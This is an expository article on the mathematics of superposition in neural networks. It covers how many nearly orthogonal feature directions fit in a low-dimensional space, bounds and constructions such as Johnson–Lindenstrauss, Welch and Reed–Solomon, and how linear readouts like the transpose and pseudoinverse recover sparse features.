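# Superposition with near-orthogonal random embeddings: how many sparse features a low-dimensional space can hold

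## What it means to store more features than dimensions

Superposition lets a layer of a neural network hold more features than it has dimensions. A layer with d neurons turns each input into a vector of d numbers. A feature is a property or object that may be present in the input, such as French text, a mention of a dog, or a question. If each feature had its own dimension, the layer could hold only d features. In superposition, each feature instead has a direction in the d-dimensional space, these directions overlap a little, and the layer's vector is the sum of the directions of the features present. This works only when few features are present at once, and there is some error in reading each of them back.

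*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The geometry does not depend on whether that hypothesis is true.

### Features, directions and the embedding

The term "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property a human would understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They had the third in mind but were not strongly committed to it. The mathematics requires only that every feature has a value on every input, and that the value is zero when the feature is absent. Let m be the number of features, f the list of their m values, and k the largest number of features active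 (nonzero) at once. Inputs are sparse when k is much smaller than m.

Feature i has a direction wᵢ, a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. The hidden vector h, which is what the layer actually holds, is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ = Wf

The embedding W is the d-by-m matrix with the feature directions as its columns. The step from feature values to h is linear, but the feature values themselves may depend nonlinearly on the text.

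The simplest way to read feature i back is to project h on the feature's own direction, which means taking the inner product wᵢ·h (multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up). Doing this for all features at once gives Wᵀh, the transpose readout. Putting in the sum for h, and using wᵢ·wᵢ = 1, gives

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the feature's own value. The remaining terms are interference, or crosstalk, which the other active features add to this feature's readout. The size of the interference depends on the overlaps wᵢ·wⱼ. For unit-length vectors, an overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 for orthogonal directions and 1 for identical ones. The matrix WᵀW has ones on its diagonal and the overlaps everywhere else. Subtracting the identity leaves the overlap matrix, whose largest absolute entry is the coherence of the embedding. If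 the overlap matrix is zero, the transpose Wᵀ recovers the feature values exactly.

The feature directions can all be mutually orthogonal only when their number, m, is at most the dimension, d. Any d mutually orthogonal directions span the whole space, so any further vector is a weighted sum of them. If that vector were orthogonal to all of them, every weight would be zero, and it would be the zero vector, which has no direction. Feature d + 1 must therefore overlap at least one of the first d.

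Two features overlap when their directions are not orthogonal, which is different from sharing neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that lie along the two axes of a plane. If both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal and nothing is lost. Superposition would produce neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but so does a rotation alone.

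### Why a language model might need the room

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) puts the number of dimensions in a language model in the thousands and the number of concepts in the millions. The case for superposition in language models starts from this mismatch. Most of those concepts are rare. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example: language models could produce facts about several of them, although their names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A dimension reserved for one such person would go unused on nearly all text.

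Rarity also limits the interference from sharing dimensions. Absent features contribute nothing to the formula above, so the interference has at most k terms, however large m is.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this picture from a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's middle layer. These are small networks that approximate a hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The lists had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the sums accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the model's activations. The low number of active entries partly reflects the training, which penalised activity. Nor is 34 million a count of the model's features, because the researchers chose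 the lengths of the lists, and about 65% of the entries in the longest one were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The result does support the claim that a few hundred directions at a time, out of a very long list, can account for much of the variance in the activations.

### Three directions in a plane

The smallest example with any geometry in it has m = 3 features in d = 2 dimensions, with the directions 120 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues noted that an equilateral triangle seems the natural arrangement for three equally important, equally rare features. In coordinates,

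w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

and every pair has overlap −1/2. Suppose that feature values are never negative. The table gives the hidden vector and the transpose readout for four inputs. Its last column shows the effect of replacing negative readouts by zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit) that is common inside neural networks.

| Feature values | Hidden vector h | Transpose readout | After ReLU |
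|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0.35) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, its readout is correct and the other two are off by −1/2. These false readings are negative whatever the size of the active value, so ReLU removes them completely. Three features stored in two dimensions can therefore be recovered perfectly when only one is active at a time.

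With two features active, ReLU still identifies the right pair if their values are equal, but it halves both values. If one value is more than twice the other, as in the third row, ReLU sets the weaker one to zero. The information is still in h, however. Each readout equals 3/2 times the feature's value minus half the sum of all three values, so the differences between readouts are 3/2 times the differences between feature values. If at most two features are active, the smallest value must be zero, so subtracting the smallest readout from all three and multiplying by 2/3 recovers every value. In the third row, this gives 2/3 × (0.8 + 0.7) = 1 for the first feature and 2/3 × (−0.1 + 0.7) = 0.4 for the second. A decoder is any procedure that estimates feature values from h, and this calculation differs from the last column of the table only in its decoder, since the embedding is the same.

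When all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and h is zero, as it is for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) map to the same point in the plane, because adding an equal amount of all three colours doesn't change h. Allowing at most two of the colours at once removes the ambiguity, but it also excludes salmon and white, which need all three.

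The ban on negative values also mattered. If feature 1 could be −1, h would be (−1, 0), the same vector as when features 2 and 3 are both 1.

This triangle has the advantage that all its interference is negative. With five directions spaced evenly around the plane, some interference is positive. Neighbours overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, so a feature of value 1 reads as 1.31 when one neighbour is also active, as Levine notes. Even when only one feature is active, its neighbours read 0.31 instead of zero. Plain ReLU doesn't remove this positive value, so a decoder has to subtract a threshold before applying ReLU.

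### Three counts that go by the name of capacity

The question of how many features a layer can hold has at least three versions, and Shi and colleagues warn that an answer to one does not apply to the others.

One version of the question is geometric and concerns how many directions fit in d dimensions when their coherence, the largest overlap between any two of them, is capped. For a fixed nonzero cap, the maximum number grows exponentially with d. Without a cap there is no limit, since even a plane contains infinitely many directions.

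Another version of the question is how many features can be active together and still be read. The answer depends on the decoder, as the triangle showed, and on the kind of guarantee. A uniform guarantee means that one embedding W works for every combination of at most k active features. For the triangle with ReLU and non-negative values, such a guarantee holds at k = 1, but at k = 3 it fails for every decoder. A fixed-set guarantee is weaker, because it means only that any one combination, chosen without looking at W, is read correctly with high probability. It does not cover combinations picked because their features point in similar directions in W, whereas a uniform guarantee does.

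The last version is about how many features a network can compute with, for instance by deriving "a question in French" from "French" and "question" while both are in superposition. Computing with features is harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of sparse yes-or-no tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute all the answers than a layer needs to store them.

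The most common mistake is probably to merge the first two versions. "Exponentially many features" refers to directions at a given k. But if each feature is active on, for instance, one input in a hundred, doubling m also doubles the typical number of active features. Elhage and colleagues found that at a fixed rate of activity, the number of recoverable features is bounded by a multiple of d that rises as features become rarer.

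### Represented and accessible

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the usual claim that networks store features linearly into two claims. Linear representation means that h is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value, or h = Wf. Linear accessibility means that each feature's value can be recovered, to within a small error, as a fixed weighted sum of the coordinates of h. Such a weighted sum is a linear readout, and its list of weights is a probe. The transpose readout is the special case that uses each feature's own direction as its probe.

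Their illustration has two features, "cat" and "happy", with non-orthogonal directions. If cat is at (1, 0) and happy is at (0.6, 0.8), their overlap is 0.6, so the transpose readout for cat gives the value of cat plus 0.6 times the value of happy. The probe (1, −0.75) does better because its inner product is 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happy direction. Similarly, the probe (0, 1.25) for happy has inner product 1 with the happy direction and 0 with the cat direction. A good linear readout needs a probe nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions, though those directions may overlap each other considerably.

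With two features in two dimensions the correction is perfect. With m greater than d it cannot be, because the map from the features f to their linear readouts has rank at most d, while the identity on m features has rank m. The size of the error depends on the case. Shi and colleagues work out an extreme one, with two independent on-or-off features in a single dimension and directions +1 and −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, so neither feature is linearly accessible to any useful accuracy even though both are linearly represented. A ReLU decoder goes wrong only when both features are on, and it explains about 99% of the variance if each is on 1% of the time.

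Elhage and colleagues listed accessibility among the benefits of linear representation, because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum and so can pick out a feature in one step. This is right when interference is small. Garg and colleagues object that linear representation alone does not keep interference small, and they prove that linear readout requires extra dimensions.

### Where the idea comes from

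Engineers built memory models that added up near-orthogonal vectors long before anyone looked for such sums in language models. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) traces the approach to the late 1980s and early 1990s. In the holographic reduced representations that Plate developed in those years, each symbol is a long random vector and a set of symbols is the sum of their vectors, so a new symbol doesn't need a new dimension. Vectors retrieved from this memory are noisy, so a "clean-up" step compares each one with every known vector and returns the closest. The matching theory of recovery is compressed sensing, which took shape around 2006 in papers by Candès, Tao, Donoho and others. It showed that a sparse vector can be reconstructed exactly from far fewer linear measurements than it has entries, if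 the decoder can solve an optimisation problem.

The idea of superposition reached neural networks through word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. The earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues know of is by Arora and colleagues, who proposed that an ambiguous word's vector is a sum of vectors for its senses. In an example Ivanitskiy and colleagues recount, the vector for "tie" contains one part close to words for clothing and another close to words for competition records. In the 2022 toy models, small networks learned superposition through training alone when the features in their synthetic data were rare enough. Plate chose the vectors in his older memory model and kept a list of them, but training determines the directions in a neural network, so researchers have to find them.

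### Ten thousand features in a thousand dimensions

A plane has too few dimensions to show why anyone would expect storing more features than dimensions to work at scale. A better example has m = 10,000 features in d = 1,000 dimensions. At most 1,000 directions can be mutually orthogonal, and the overlap must be kept small for each of just under 50 million pairs of features.

Ten features per dimension is a modest ratio by current standards. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of sparse autoencoders for the Qwen language models, includes one that has about 80,000 entries for a hidden vector of 5,120 dimensions, or sixteen per dimension, and allows 50 or 100 entries to be active at once. Those numbers are also design choices, but they are a rough guide to which values of k are worth trying.

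The 10,000 directions can be chosen at random. One standard construction, which Garg and colleagues use in a proof, sets each coordinate of each direction randomly to +1/√1000 or −1/√1000. Each direction then has length exactly 1, and two of them typically have an overlap of about 0.03, positive or negative. When a single feature is active, each of the other 9,999 readouts is off by roughly that much, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. When 50 or 100 are active, each readout adds up that many small errors of random sign, and in some of the 10,000 readouts the errors will cancel less than usual.

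## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space

Some of the almost 50 million pairs in the random embedding will overlap by more than the typical 0.03. The largest overlap depends on how quickly overlaps become rarer as they get larger. Calculating that rate also gives the number of directions that fit in d dimensions when no overlap may exceed a cap ε.

### The overlap of two random directions

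When the coordinates are random signs divided by √d, the overlap between two directions is the sum of d coordinate products, each equally likely to be +1/d or −1/d, so its mean is zero. The products are independent and each has variance 1/d², so the overlap has variance 1/d and typical size (root mean square) 1/√d.

Two directions drawn uniformly from the sphere have the same typical overlap. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of the second direction's d coordinates add up to 1, and they all have the same average because the distribution is the same along every axis. The squared overlap therefore averages 1/d.

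Large overlaps are much rarer than the variance alone would suggest. Let S be the sum of d random signs, so that the overlap is S/d. For any positive number s, the average of exp(sX) over a single random sign X is (eˢ + e⁻ˢ)/2, which is at most exp(s²/2). Since the signs are independent, the average of exp(sS) is at most exp(ds²/2). Whenever S reaches dε, exp(sS) is at least exp(sdε), and a positive quantity can only be that large with probability at most its average divided by exp(sdε). Choosing s = ε makes this probability exp(−dε²/2). Negative overlaps are just as likely, which doubles it:

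P(|wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2)

This is Hoeffding's inequality, which Garg and colleagues use in their proof, and uniformly random directions obey the same bound.

For d = 1,000, an overlap of 0.1 is about three times the typical size. The inequality allows up to 1.3% of pairs to exceed it, and the true share is roughly 0.15%. With 10,000 features, that is about 75,000 of the 50 million pairs, so each feature has an overlap above 0.1 with about 15 others on average. For an overlap of 0.2, the inequality allows at most 4 in a billion pairs to exceed it, so the expected number of such pairs is at most 0.2.

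### From one pair to all pairs

The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. This is the union bound, and it doesn't require the pairs to be independent. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of directions, so the probability that any overlap reaches ε is less than m² exp(−dε²/2). This is at most 1 when

m ≤ exp(dε²/4)

For any such m, there is some chance that m random directions all stay below the cap, so an arrangement that does must exist. Raising that chance to 99% reduces the number of directions only by a factor of ten, because the bound on the probability of failure scales with m².

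For d = 4,096, the formula gives about 28,000 directions at ε = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ at ε = 0.2, because doubling ε quadruples the exponent. For d = 768, it gives about 2,200 at ε = 0.2 but only 7 at ε = 0.1, even though the space holds 768 exactly orthogonal directions. The formula falls short here because it relies on choosing directions at random. The typical overlap between random directions in 768 dimensions is 0.036, and 0.1 is less than three times that, so a random set soon contains a pair that overlaps by more than 0.1.

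The union bound also shows that m directions can meet any cap on overlap above √(4 ln m / d), where ln is the natural logarithm. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this threshold is 0.19. The largest overlap we would expect to find is slightly smaller, about 0.18, which is nearly six times the typical overlap.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Explanations of superposition often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for the exponential number of nearly orthogonal directions. The lemma applies to any n points in a Euclidean space of any dimension. These points can be mapped into a space with on the order of ln n / ε² dimensions so that every squared distance changes by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

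To get feature directions out of it, start with m orthogonal unit vectors in m dimensions, one for each feature, and add the origin to the list of points. Shift the map f so that the origin stays where it is. For two of the vectors, a and b,

2 f(a)·f(b) = |f(a)|² + |f(b)|² − |f(a) − f(b)|²

Before the mapping, the three terms on the right were 1, 1 and 2. The mapping changes them by at most ε, ε and 2ε, so the inner product, which was zero, is now at most 2ε in size. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 raises this bound only slightly. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, use the same identity to show that preserving distances also preserves inner products.

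The lemma thus gives the same exponential growth in dε² as the direct count, but with worse constants. The usual proof is also similar. It bounds the probability that a random matrix distorts the distance between two points, then applies the union bound over all pairs. That matrix is an embedding W whose columns are the images of the m unit vectors.

The lemma is known to be optimal in the sense that some sets of points need as many dimensions as it gives. Nearly orthogonal sets aren't always among them, so the lemma's optimality doesn't imply that random directions are optimal. Larsen and Nelson (2014), in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction*, point out that the lemma is not optimal for the simplex (a set of equally spaced points) when ε is small. Their 2016 proof needed a different kind of hard example, with points that include sums of many basis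 vectors.

*The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) settles the worst case up to a constant factor. The required dimension is of order ln(2 + ε²n)/ε², or the dimension that the points already span if that is smaller, and a linear map achieves it. For 10,000 orthogonal vectors and ε = 0.1, the logarithm falls from ln n = 9.2 to 4.6. The constant is unspecified, so the bound doesn't give an actual number of dimensions, but the result shows that a carefully built matrix can improve on a purely random one.

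### Limits on any arrangement

However the directions are arranged, their squared overlaps have a minimum total. The proof, which Shi and colleagues give in a few lines, uses the matrix WᵀW of all inner products. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m. Its rank is at most d, so at most d of the eigenvalues are nonzero. Among lists of d numbers with sum m, the sum of squares is smallest when all of them equal m/d, and it is then m²/d. But the sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW, of which the diagonal contributes m. Subtracting that leaves

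Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ m²/d − m = m(m − d)/d

For the 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions the minimum is 90,000, counting each pair twice. Random directions average m(m − 1)/d, which is 99,990.

An arrangement reaches the minimum when it is a tight frame, meaning that all d eigenvalues equal m/d, or equivalently that WWᵀ is m/d times the identity. The directions of a tight frame cover the space evenly, but the individual overlaps can be very unequal. For example, five directions spaced evenly around a plane form a tight frame with the minimum total of 7.5, although neighbours overlap by 0.31 and the other pairs by −0.81.

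The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average one. Dividing the minimum total by the m(m − 1) ordered pairs and taking the square root gives the Welch bound on coherence:

max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

The Welch bound is 0.030 in the running example. When m is much larger than d, it is close to 1/√d, as the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes. Only an equiangular tight frame, a tight frame whose overlaps all have the same absolute size, reaches the bound. The triangle in the plane is an example. According to *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026), such a frame can have at most d(d + 1)/2 directions. For d = 1,000 this limit is 500,500, which allows 10,000 directions but doesn't guarantee that a frame of that size exists.

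The Welch bound is strict for very small caps but loosens quickly as the cap grows. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Chawin and Haviv, 2025) uses the same eigenvalue argument to show that fewer than 2d directions fit if ε is at most 1/√(2d). In 1,000 dimensions, a cap of 0.022 allows fewer than 2,000 directions. At 0.030 the limit is just under 10,000, and at 1/√d ≈ 0.032 the argument no longer gives any limit.

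For larger caps there is a rank bound by the mathematician Noga Alon. Take an m-by-m matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries at most ε in size, where ε is at least 1/√m and less than 1/2. As Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, proves, its rank is at least

c ln m / (ε² ln(1/ε))

for some fixed positive constant c. Applied to WᵀW, whose rank is at most d, this caps m at exp(C d ε² ln(1/ε)), with C = 1/c.

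The proof raises every entry of the matrix to some power p. The ones stay ones and the overlaps shrink to at most εᵖ. The rank grows, but to at most the binomial coefficient C(d + p − 1, p). If p is large enough, the new overlaps are so small that, by the eigenvalue argument, the rank is more than half the size of the matrix (or of a suitable part of it). Combining this with the upper bound on the rank gives a lower bound on d.

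This upper bound has the same form as the random count, apart from the constant and the factor ln(1/ε) in the exponent. Alon left open whether that factor can be removed when m is large enough for a given ε, but it is necessary at ε = 1/√m.

Coding theorists approach the same count through bounds on how many points fit on a sphere when every pair must be at least a given distance apart. For decades the best general bound in high dimensions was Kabatiansky and Levenshtein's from 1978, according to *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) improved on it. *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds* (2026) explains that the main idea behind the corresponding result for binary codes is to attach a subspace to each codeword, where the older proof attached a line, and that the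 improvement for spheres relies on similar ideas. These results lower the upper bound on the number of directions but don't provide any new directions.

### Binary labels and other deliberate arrangements

A simple explicit arrangement is to give each feature a d-bit binary label and use the bits as coordinates, with +1/√d for a one and −1/√d for a zero. This produces 2ᵈ different directions. Two labels picked at random differ in about half their bits, so their overlap is typically about 1/√d, as for random sign vectors. But two labels that differ in a single bit have an overlap of 1 − 2/d, which is almost 1, so a useful code has to leave such pairs out. Alon calls a binary code ε-balanced if any two codewords differ in a share of positions between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2, which is the same as an overlap between −ε and ε.

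Fourteen bits are enough to give each of 10,000 features a distinct label, since 2¹⁴ = 16,384. Repeating those bits 71 times would fill 994 dimensions but leave every overlap unchanged, so labels that differ in one bit would still overlap by 0.86. Relabelling the features at random in each of the 71 blocks reduces the typical overlap to about 0.03, because each pair's overlap becomes an average of 71 unrelated overlaps. But the result is then hardly different from choosing all the signs at random.

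Parities can spread the labels out using fewer random bits. Each of the 1,000 coordinates gets a random subset of the 14 bit positions, and is positive if the label has an even number of ones in that subset and negative if it has an odd number. Any two different labels disagree on a random parity with probability exactly 1/2, so Hoeffding's inequality applies as before. Whether they disagree depends only on the positions in which the labels differ, so the union bound has to cover only the 16,383 possible patterns of difference instead of all 134 million pairs of labels. It guarantees that some choice of subsets keeps the overlaps between all 16,384 directions below 0.145. This is better than the 0.19 guaranteed for 10,000 fully random directions, and it takes 14,000 random bits instead of 10 million.

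Adding directions one at a time gives a similar gain, roughly squaring the count from the union bound. Each existing direction rules out at most a fraction 2 exp(−dε²/2) of the sphere, so another fits as long as there are fewer than exp(dε²/2)/2 already.

Larsen and Nelson mention that, for sufficiently small ε, constructions based on Reed–Solomon codes fit more nearly orthogonal vectors than the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma provides. These codes use polynomials. A small example works modulo the prime 31 and gives each feature its own polynomial p(x) of degree at most 2, which allows 31³ = 29,791 features. The coordinates form 31 blocks of 31, one block for each value of x. In block x, the feature's vector has a 1 at position p(x) and 0 elsewhere, with 1/31 then subtracted from every coordinate.

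Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree for at most two values of *x*. If they agree for *a* values, the inner product of their vectors is *a* − 1. Each vector has squared length 30, so after rescaling to length 1 the overlap is −1/30, 0 or 1/30. The coordinates in every block add up to zero, so the vectors occupy only 31 × 30 = 930 dimensions. Almost 30,000 directions therefore fit in fewer than 1,000 dimensions with a coherence of 0.033, whereas placing just 10,000 directions at random gives a coherence of about 0.18.

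Higher degrees give more directions but also larger overlaps. The table compares the three methods, using the largest prime that fits the dimension (23, 31 or 61) and the highest degree the cap allows.

| Dimensions d | Cap ε | All at random, exp(dε²/4) | One at a time, exp(dε²/2)/2 | Polynomials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.1 | 7 | 23 | 280,000 |
| 768 | 0.2 | 2,200 | 2.3 million | 150 million |
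| 1,000 | 0.1 | 12 | 74 | 29 million |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 22,000 | 240 million | 850 billion |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 28,000 | 390 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4,096 | 0.2 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 × 10³⁵ | 10²⁵ |

These are all guaranteed minimums, so the true maximum may be far higher. The polynomials give the larger count in every row except the last, where the maximum allowed overlap is more than twelve times the typical random overlap.

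*Kernelized Linear Attention* compares the Welch bound with random placement for 100,000 vectors with overlaps of at most 0.05. The Welch bound requires at least 399 dimensions, and the random estimate is about 18,421. This gap can be misleading, because polynomials of degree at most 3 modulo 41 give 2.8 million vectors within the same overlap limit in 1,640 dimensions.

Careful placement hardly beats random placement in how fast the number of directions grows with d. Alon's bound shows that no arrangement can improve the exponent by more than a factor of order ln(1/ε). Because ε is squared in the exponent, careful placement can reduce the overlap for a given number of directions by at most a factor of order √ln(1/ε). The constants hidden in these bounds matter a good deal at the sizes in the table.

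Even at ordinary sizes, random directions are close to optimal in root-mean-square overlap, which is the more relevant measure for interference. For 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, it is 0.0316, and the lowest possible value is 0.0300. Careful placement can remove the rare large overlaps but can't reduce the ordinary small ones much. When a readout adds up interference from many features with independent random signs, the typical error depends on the mean square overlap, so even the best arrangement would reduce the error by only about 5%.

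### Why a count of directions is not a count of features

All these counts limit the overlap between pairs of features, but a hidden vector is a sum over all the active features. With a cap of 0.1, a single feature of value 1 causes interference of at most 0.1, but ten such features could together contribute as much as the feature being read if their overlaps with it all had the same sign. The number of dimensions needed to rule this out depends on k, which doesn't appear in exp(dε²/4).

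Shi and colleagues also warn that separating directions pairwise does not guarantee that their sums can be recovered. The polynomial arrangement shows this despite its low coherence. Its 29,791 polynomials include the 31 constant ones, p(x) = 0 to p(x) = 30. Added together, these put one 1 in every position of each block, and subtracting 1/31 for each of the 31 polynomials brings every coordinate to zero. If exactly those 31 features are active with equal values, h is therefore zero, the same problem that the triangle has with three directions.

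Random directions avoid this failure, even though their coherence is more than five times as high. If they are uniform on the sphere, any 1,000 of them in 1,000 dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1, so two different inputs with at most 500 active features each never produce the same hidden vector. But they may produce nearly the same one, and then a little noise or rounding in h is enough to make the two inputs indistinguishable.

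## Reading features back with an approximate inverse

Even if no two sparse inputs share a hidden vector, we still need a way to recover the feature values from h. When m is greater than d, no matrix can undo W, because passing through d dimensions limits the rank to d.

Any linear readout makes errors on some inputs, even among those with only one active feature. Matrices act on sums term by term, so a matrix that correctly recovered every input with a single active feature would also correctly recover every sum of such inputs. Every input is such a sum, and no matrix can recover all inputs when there are more features than dimensions.

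### Why the transpose comes close

Write E for the overlap matrix, so that WᵀW = I + E, where I is the identity. Without outside noise, the transpose readout is

Wᵀh = WᵀWf = f + Ef

and its error is Ef. Because the individual overlaps are small, so is the error when few features are active.

Although the entries of E are small, together they can produce a large error. In the running example, each row has 9,999 overlaps, whose squares add up to about 10. If all 10,000 features were active with independent random signs, the typical error would be √10, about three times the size of the feature values, so the transpose is close to an inverse only on sparse inputs.

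The usual way to improve an approximate inverse, applying I − E to the readout, fails here for the same reason. If E were small, I − E would nearly undo I + E and cancel most of the error. The result is f − E²f. When a single feature is active with value 1, its entry in E²f is the sum of its squared overlaps, which is about 10, so its "corrected" readout is about −9 instead of 1.

### Signal, interference and outside noise

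A real hidden vector may also contain rounding errors, or content that the list of features leaves out. Call this outside noise ξ, so that h = Wf + ξ. Shi and colleagues split the readout of feature i by any probe v into three parts:

v·h = (v·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (v·wⱼ) fⱼ + v·ξ

These are the signal, the interference and the projected noise. For the transpose, v is wᵢ and the signal is exactly fᵢ, so the error is the interference plus the projected noise. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) starts its analysis from this error.

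An inactive feature receives interference from all k active features, while an active feature receives it only from the other k − 1. This interference can make an inactive feature look active or hide an active one.

To find the typical size of the interference, suppose that the directions are random and every active feature has the value 1. The direction of an inactive feature is then independent of Wf. The squared dot product of a random direction with a vector averages 1/d of the vector's squared length, as the previous section showed for vectors of length 1. The squared length of Wf averages k, because the k active directions each contribute 1 and their overlaps average zero. The interference therefore has mean zero and variance k/d. For an active feature, the interference comes only from the other k − 1 active features, so the variance is (k − 1)/d.

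In 1,000 dimensions with k = 50 active features, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.22 on both active and inactive features. The difference between k and k − 1 matters only when very few features are active.

These variances do not depend on m, the number of stored features. It affects only the number of readouts that could be wrong, and therefore the error rates when we use a threshold to decide which features are present.

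Once W is fixed, the same active features with the same values always cause the same errors, so interference, unlike ordinary noise, does not average out over repeated readings. The variance describes how the errors vary across different embeddings, or across the thousands of readouts from one hidden vector.

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, found the same behaviour in networks that store a sequence by adding up random vectors. Their formula for retrieval accuracy matched simulations for vectors of random signs, Gaussian values or random complex phases. Setting most coordinates to zero also made no difference until some vectors were all zeros. The distribution matters slightly when few items are stored. Unnormalised Gaussian vectors vary slightly in length, so the signal also fluctuates and the variance for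 a stored item is (k + 1)/d instead of (k − 1)/d.

When the active values differ, the interference variance on an inactive feature is the sum of their squares divided by d, so a few strong features can dominate the error. One feature of value 10 adds interference of about 0.3 to every other readout, which is enough to hide a feature of value 0.1. Vompa notes that multiplying h by a constant scales signal and interference equally, so a normalisation step that fixes the length of h leaves their ratio unchanged.

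If the coordinates of the outside noise ξ are independent with variance σ², the projection of ξ onto any unit vector also has variance σ². This noise is independent of the interference, so the readout of an inactive feature has variance k/d + σ². With 50 active features in 1,000 dimensions and σ = 0.1, the variance is 0.05 + 0.01, and the noise raises the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.24. For a given error tolerance, more interference leaves less room for outside noise.

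This analysis assumes that the directions are independent of which features occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that interference behaves like unstructured noise when features are sparse and only weakly correlated. If features tend to occur together, a network can give them directions with positive overlaps, so that the interference reinforces the signal. The estimate k/d can then be much too high or much too low, depending on whether the input contains the usual combinations.

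### The best linear inverse is mostly a smaller transpose

The transpose needs no calculation beyond W itself, but another matrix might recover the features more accurately. Suppose that the feature values are uncorrelated, with mean zero and the same variance, and that there is no outside noise. The expected squared error of the transpose, summed over all features, is then that variance times the sum of the squared entries of E. The previous section showed that this sum is at least m(m − d)/d, a minimum that a tight frame reaches.

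Any linear readout from d dimensions has rank at most d, so its squared error from the identity on m features is at least m − d. Shi and colleagues compare this minimum with the error of the transpose, which is m/d times as large on a tight frame. In the running example, the transpose has an error of 90,000 and the best linear readout has an error of 9,000.

That looks like a tenfold improvement, but it does nothing for telling active and inactive features apart. The best linear readout in this setting is the pseudoinverse,

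W⁺ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹

For a tight frame, WWᵀ is m/d times the identity, so W⁺ is (d/m)Wᵀ. Here d/m is 0.1, so using W⁺ multiplies every transpose readout by 0.1. A feature of value 1 reads as 0.1 on average, and the interference is also ten times smaller. The order of the readouts stays the same, and a threshold of 0.05 on the new readouts selects exactly the features that a threshold of 0.5 selected before.

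The pseudoinverse has a lower squared error than the transpose because nearly all features are absent on any one input. The transpose reads every present feature without bias, but makes small errors on thousands of absent ones. In units of the variance of a feature's value, the transpose's squared error per feature is 9, all of it from interference. The pseudoinverse's is 0.9, of which 0.81 comes from shrinking the signal and 0.09 from interference. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1, so the transpose's error is nine times larger than that of a method that ignores h.

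A random embedding is not quite a tight frame, so its pseudoinverse differs slightly from a rescaled transpose. The table compares four readouts of 10,000 features in 1,000 random directions. The interference column gives the standard deviation of the readout on inactive features when 50 features have the value 1.

| Readout | Value 1 reads as | Interference | Signal ÷ interference | Squared error per feature |
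|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transpose | 1 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Transpose divided by 11 | 0.09 | 0.020 | 4.5 | 0.91 |
| Pseudoinverse | 0.10 | 0.021 | 4.7 | 0.90 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | none | 1 |

Dividing the transpose by 11 achieves almost all of the pseudoinverse's reduction in squared error. The pseudoinverse also improves the ratio of signal to interference by 5%, about as much as replacing the random directions with a tight frame would.

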